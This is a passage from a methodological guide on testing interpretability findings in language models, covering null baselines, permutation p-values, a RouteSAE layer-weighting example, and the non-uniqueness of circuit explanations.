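$$T = \min\left(\frac{w_1 + w_2}{2},\, \frac{w_7 + w_8}{2}\right) - \frac{w_3 + w_4 + w_5 + w_6}{4}.$$

Equal weights give 0, and the highest possible score is 0.25. Because the score uses the lower of the two ends, a preference for shallow layers alone does not count as a U. Suppose the first run gives weights of 0.18, 0.16, 0.10, 0.08, 0.08, 0.10, 0.14 and 0.16. Then $T = 0.15 - 0.09 = 0.06$.

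Component names need the same care. Earlier researchers had labelled one of Pythia 160M's attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) a "previous-token head". In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) checked the head on 150 passages and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

### What the loss permits

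The next step is to work out on paper whether the tool could show a different pattern with the same loss. For example, a crosscoder can split a shared concept into two latents without raising its loss, and a verbalizer can swap two words if its reconstructor swaps them too. When such a change is possible, a low loss is no evidence for one version of the pattern over the other.

In RouteSAE, flatter probabilities lower the loss. This pulls $T$ towards 0 whatever Llama is like, so a weak U would not show that the layers are similar. The researcher can remove this effect by training a second version that compares the reconstruction with the unscaled activation. If this version scores 0.07, the flaw in the loss did not create the U.

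According to the equations, the router has one row of parameters for each layer and takes the sum of all layers' activations as input. If every row starts from the same random distribution, the tool treats the outer and middle layers alike, so a U-shaped pattern across layers that recurs over many seeds must come from the activations. But the pattern might appear because the outer layers are easier to reconstruct, in which case it would be little evidence of where concepts are strongest.

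### A null for each rival source

A good null removes the claimed property and as little else as possible. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) used BERT's word embeddings to predict which properties people associate with a concept, such as the category it belongs to. On one dataset the score was 0.25, close to the 0.27 that the method reached when it predicted the properties from themselves. Shuffling the properties lowered the score to 0.10. The paper describes this as nearly the original score, but its own figures do not support that. The result of a narrower null is more worrying. When the researchers replaced only the categories with random ones, the score fell only to 0.23, so a high score is weak evidence that the embeddings encode the right categories. The drop may be small partly because categories are only some of the properties.

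Weak nulls can also let false findings through. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) tested whether a model's gene embeddings reflect which genes regulate which. Genes that are active together tend to have similar embeddings even if neither regulates the other, so a strict null shuffled the labels only among gene pairs with similar joint activity. Many signals that looked convincing under weaker nulls disappeared under stricter ones.

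The null comparison should also repeat the fitting procedure. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) compares a fitted direction with both a random direction drawn to resemble typical activations and a direction fitted to shuffled labels. The shuffled-label null is stricter because it includes whatever the fitting procedure can produce by itself.

| Null | What beating it rules out | What it leaves open |
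|---|---|---|
| Random labels | Chance; also memorising, if the random labels recur in the test | Anything else the examples in a class share, such as format |
| Randomised weights | The architecture and the input text as the full explanation | Whether the model uses the property |
| One reinitialised block | That the finding is independent of what this block learned | Whether the block computes the property or later blocks fail on unfamiliar input |
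| Rotated activations | For claims about single neurons, that any other axes would do as well | Anything a retrained linear probe can read, since it can undo the rotation |
| Partly trained checkpoints | That the pattern was equally strong before the model learned the task | Whatever else the model learned in the meantime |
| Frozen tool parts | That random values in those parts are good enough | How much the other parts adapted to the model |
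| Random routing, kept stable | That any stable division of the data works as well | Whether the model has a matching division |
| Another model | That any model reading the same prompts would give the same result | Whether the first model merely represents the prompts in more detail |

A result that is stronger in a trained model than in one with randomised weights shows that training matters, but not what kind of training. To study that, *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compares models trained in the same way on children's stories and on code.

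Shi and colleagues included a random-routing baseline, which gives every layer equal weight. Its latents were easier to interpret than those of an ordinary TopK SAE but harder than RouteSAE's. Access to several layers may therefore explain part of RouteSAE's advantage. This baseline cannot test the U-shaped pattern, because its weights are equal by design.

The plan tests the U against two nulls, each with 39 random versions. One keeps Llama's token embeddings and randomises everything else. The other keeps the trained Llama but multiplies each layer's activations by a different random rotation. Rotation preserves the lengths of a layer's activations and the angles between them, but a concept no longer has the same direction in different layers, so the dictionary cannot represent it with one latent that is strongest at a particular layer. If the U persists under rotation, it does not depend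 on such shared concepts, but if it disappears, the result is harder to interpret because separate rotations also make the dictionary's task harder.

### Matching the null and repeating the analysis

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) shows how an unmatched null can mislead. Mahale searched GPT-2 small for circuits, small sets of connections that account for a behaviour. The behaviour was completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale ran the search with 15,840 combinations of published settings, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short claim about its size and the layers that dominate it.

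Two random combinations gave different claims 73% of the time, compared with 68% for random circuits, so the search seemed less consistent than chance. But random circuits with 1,000 or more connections touch every component of the network and therefore always lead to the same claim. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size, the search gave different claims 27% of the time, compared with 42% for random circuits.

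Most of the disagreement came from the settings. The most common claim, based on 41% of the circuits, was that early layers were responsible for the behaviour, and the second most common, based on 28%, was that late layers were. Fixing the random seed, which here selected the prompts, reduced disagreement by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while fixing the measure used to evaluate circuits reduced it by 14 points. Someone who only repeated the search with new seeds would have thought the result far more stable than it was.

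Circuits with different structures can implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different circuits that worked interchangeably in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In Mahale's study, however, which covers only one small model and one task, the circuits' functional agreement was close to chance.

Null comparisons also need to be repeated, because a single random sample can be unrepresentative. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), removing one random set of attention heads from Pythia 1B raised the measured rate from 4% to 36%. Across eight other random sets, the rate averaged 8%.

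In the example, every random copy of Llama gets the same dictionary size, amount of text and tuning as the real one. The researcher also runs the tool on Llama with five seeds and with several dictionary sizes and sparsity levels, because Shi and colleagues report that dictionary size and sparsity affect the weights. If $T$ ranges from 0.055 to 0.064 across the seeds and from 0.04 to 0.08 across those settings, the U is stable enough to test.

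### Comparing the effect with the null

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a permutation-style p-value. If $B$ is the number of null runs and $T_b$ is the score of run $b$, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

Suppose none of the 39 random Llamas reaches the observed 0.060. Then $p = 1/40 = 0.025$, so a U this strong would be unusual without training. But if the random Llamas average 0.035 and mostly score between 0.015 and 0.055, more than half of the U appears without any training of the layers. Only the excess of about 0.025 is evidence of something learned, and it mostly ranges from 0.005 to 0.045 depending on which random Llama is used for comparison.

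Suppose that 11 of 39 runs with separate rotations reach 0.060. This gives $p = 12/40 = 0.30$, so there is no good evidence that the U depends on concepts shared between layers.

Each random Llama gets one run of the tool, so the test should use one run on the real Llama, with a seed chosen in advance. Five runs on the real Llama show how much the tool varies, but they are not five independently trained models. The number of runs on random Llamas limits how low the p-value can go, to 0.048 with 20 runs and 0.0099 with 100. Someone who tests twelve layers separately and divides the 5% threshold by twelve needs at least 239 such runs.

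The paper's comparisons of BERT with its random copies used this test. A further experiment used probes trained to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia 160M's activations on their names. It compared these with probes on 100 random copies of the model that kept the trained token embeddings. The embeddings alone gave an explained variance of about 0.45, roughly 100 standard deviations above guessing. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer.

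The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the random copies differ so little from each other that the gap was about 25 standard deviations by the end of the network. This is convincing evidence that training improved the representation of geography, although most of what the probe could read was already in the embeddings.

### A different tool

Training a tool with several seeds cannot expose an error that its loss encourages every time. A tool with a different objective may not make that error, so agreement between the two is some evidence that a finding belongs to the model, though they could still share another mistake. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that whether methods agree is a separate and easier question than whether any of them has found the true factors.

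*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) analysed the weights of SAE latents without using activations. It also found a U-shape: semantic latents were distributed in a U across layers in models that use the same embedding table for input and output, but not in models with separate tables. This is encouraging for Shi and colleagues, but their U is a sum of router probabilities, which is a different measurement.

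The plan is therefore to train an ordinary SAE, which has no router to influence the result, at each of the eight layers, then match latents between layers and record where each is most active relative to the length of the activations. If most word-level latents peak in the two shallowest layers, but latents for longer patterns peak equally often at every depth, that would support half of Shi and colleagues' explanation, independently of the U.

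### An intervention with the right replacement

The researcher can test whether Llama uses these latents by removing them at different layers and measuring how its predictions change. Changes at earlier layers can affect more of the layers that follow, so the researcher needs to compare each removal with the removal of equally active random latents at the same layer.

The choice of replacement for a removed value matters. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small Qwen model questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons had a similar effect on reworded and new questions, so they looked like neurons for knowledge of capitals.

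The model needed these neurons, but replacing their values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. Their values were nearly the same whatever the question, so they did not seem to carry information about any particular city. A comparison with random neurons could not have revealed this.

### Several explanations that fit equally well

Some uncertainty remains even with perfect nulls and unlimited data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. An input $X$ is 0 or 1, two components $A$ and $B$ both copy it, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Switching off either component alone leaves the output unchanged, so a circuit with only $A$ and a circuit with only $B$ both reproduce the output perfectly. The two circuits are also equally simple, so we can't choose between them by preferring the simpler one.

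Further interventions can settle this case. Forcing $A$ to 1 when $X$ is 0 changes the network's output to 1. The circuit with only $B$ predicts 0, so it is wrong. The same test on $B$ rules out the circuit with only $A$, which leaves the circuit with both components. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the candidate explanations for a network small enough to search completely, which computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and each circuit had an average of about 536 valid interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. Starting from two possible algorithms, they found 159 perfect ways to locate them in the network. When they enlarged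 each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. The same algorithm in two places counts as two incompatible explanations, and XOR has only four input combinations to get right. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but no network in the experiments on size had only one circuit interpretation.

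Yavuz found a similar problem in three pretrained language models. Copying 12 neurons' values from "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" into a question whose answer is Scar shifted the answer to Simba. Copying values this way made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 two-step questions, while copying them into random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to make the model prefer the intermediate answer. Yavuz compared only the model's scores for the two answers and did not test these separate subsets by having the model generate an answer.

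Searching for a known algorithm inside a network can make the problem worse, because the search uses a trained tool. In causal abstraction, a researcher proposes an algorithm with an intermediate variable and trains a map that locates the variable in the network's activations. The researcher then copies that part of the activations from a run on one input into a run on another and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, almost any algorithm fits any network that solves the task. The main conditions are that no layer loses information about the input and that every output remains reachable from every layer.

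One test used the task of completing a sentence with the right name. With a complex enough map, the proposed algorithm fitted randomly initialised Pythia models perfectly. In the 410-million-parameter model, the fit was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. The fit with linear maps tracked the model's progress much more closely, but these maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so they may also have learned part of it.

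The complex maps failed on names that had not appeared in training. As with selectivity, the researcher has to separate what the tool learned from what was already in the activations. Testing on new names is a practical way to do this, and Sutter and colleagues' theorem does not guarantee that a map will pass.

A pragmatic reply is that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts what people want to know. Méloux and colleagues discuss this view, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* largely accepts it but argues that an explanation that looks useful must still be tested against a null. The reply is reasonable, but researchers must say which predictions they mean. In the two-component network, the circuit with only $A$ predicts every ordinary output correctly, but if an engineer removed $A$ to stop a dangerous behaviour, $B$ would still produce it. When several explanations remain,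 as they do here, the accurate report is that either component is enough, even if the method returned only one.

### The wording each result allows

For the U-shaped weights, the plan can fix the permitted wording before anyone sees the results:

| Result | Strongest wording |
|---|---|
| The U does not recur over seeds | "One RouteSAE run gave the outer layers more weight." |
| It recurs, but is as strong in random Llamas | "RouteSAE gives the outer layers more weight whether or not Llama is trained." |
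| It is stronger than in random Llamas, but separate rotations preserve it | "Training strengthens a difference between layers that affects RouteSAE's weights." |
| It beats both nulls and persists with the corrected loss | "The extra weight partly depends on what Llama learned and on how directions match between layers." |
| Layer-by-layer SAEs also find early peaks for words and late peaks for longer patterns | "Two kinds of tool suggest that these concepts are strongest at different depths." |
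| Removing the latents where they peak has the largest effect, relative to random latents | "Llama's predictions depend most on these latents at those depths." |

The hypothetical results allow the wording about training, because the U shape remained after separate rotations. The layer-by-layer SAEs might also support the claim that word-level concepts are strongest in shallow layers, but that claim would need to be tested against its own nulls.

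### When computing time is short

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that several nulls take little compute, since shuffling labels, rotating activations or reinitialising one block doesn't require retraining the model. For a trained tool, however, retraining the tool on each null usually takes the most compute. The plan above needs 78 such runs for the two nulls alone.

Wording the claim carefully and examining the loss take little effort, so researchers should never skip either. After those, the most valuable steps are running a null for the most plausible rival explanation and training with at least one more seed. Researchers can also train smaller tools on less text if they treat the real model and the null the same way, but the result then applies only to the smaller tools.

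A comparison with four random Llamas cannot give a p-value below 0.2, but it can still be informative. If all four had a U as strong as the real one, there would be little reason to attribute the real one to Llama's training. Researchers can postpone the large grid of settings and the second tool if they limit their claim to one tool and one configuration. They can also postpone the intervention, unless they claim that the model uses what the tool found or someone plans to edit the model because of it. Exploratory work needs fewer of these checks if researchers present its findings as hypotheses.
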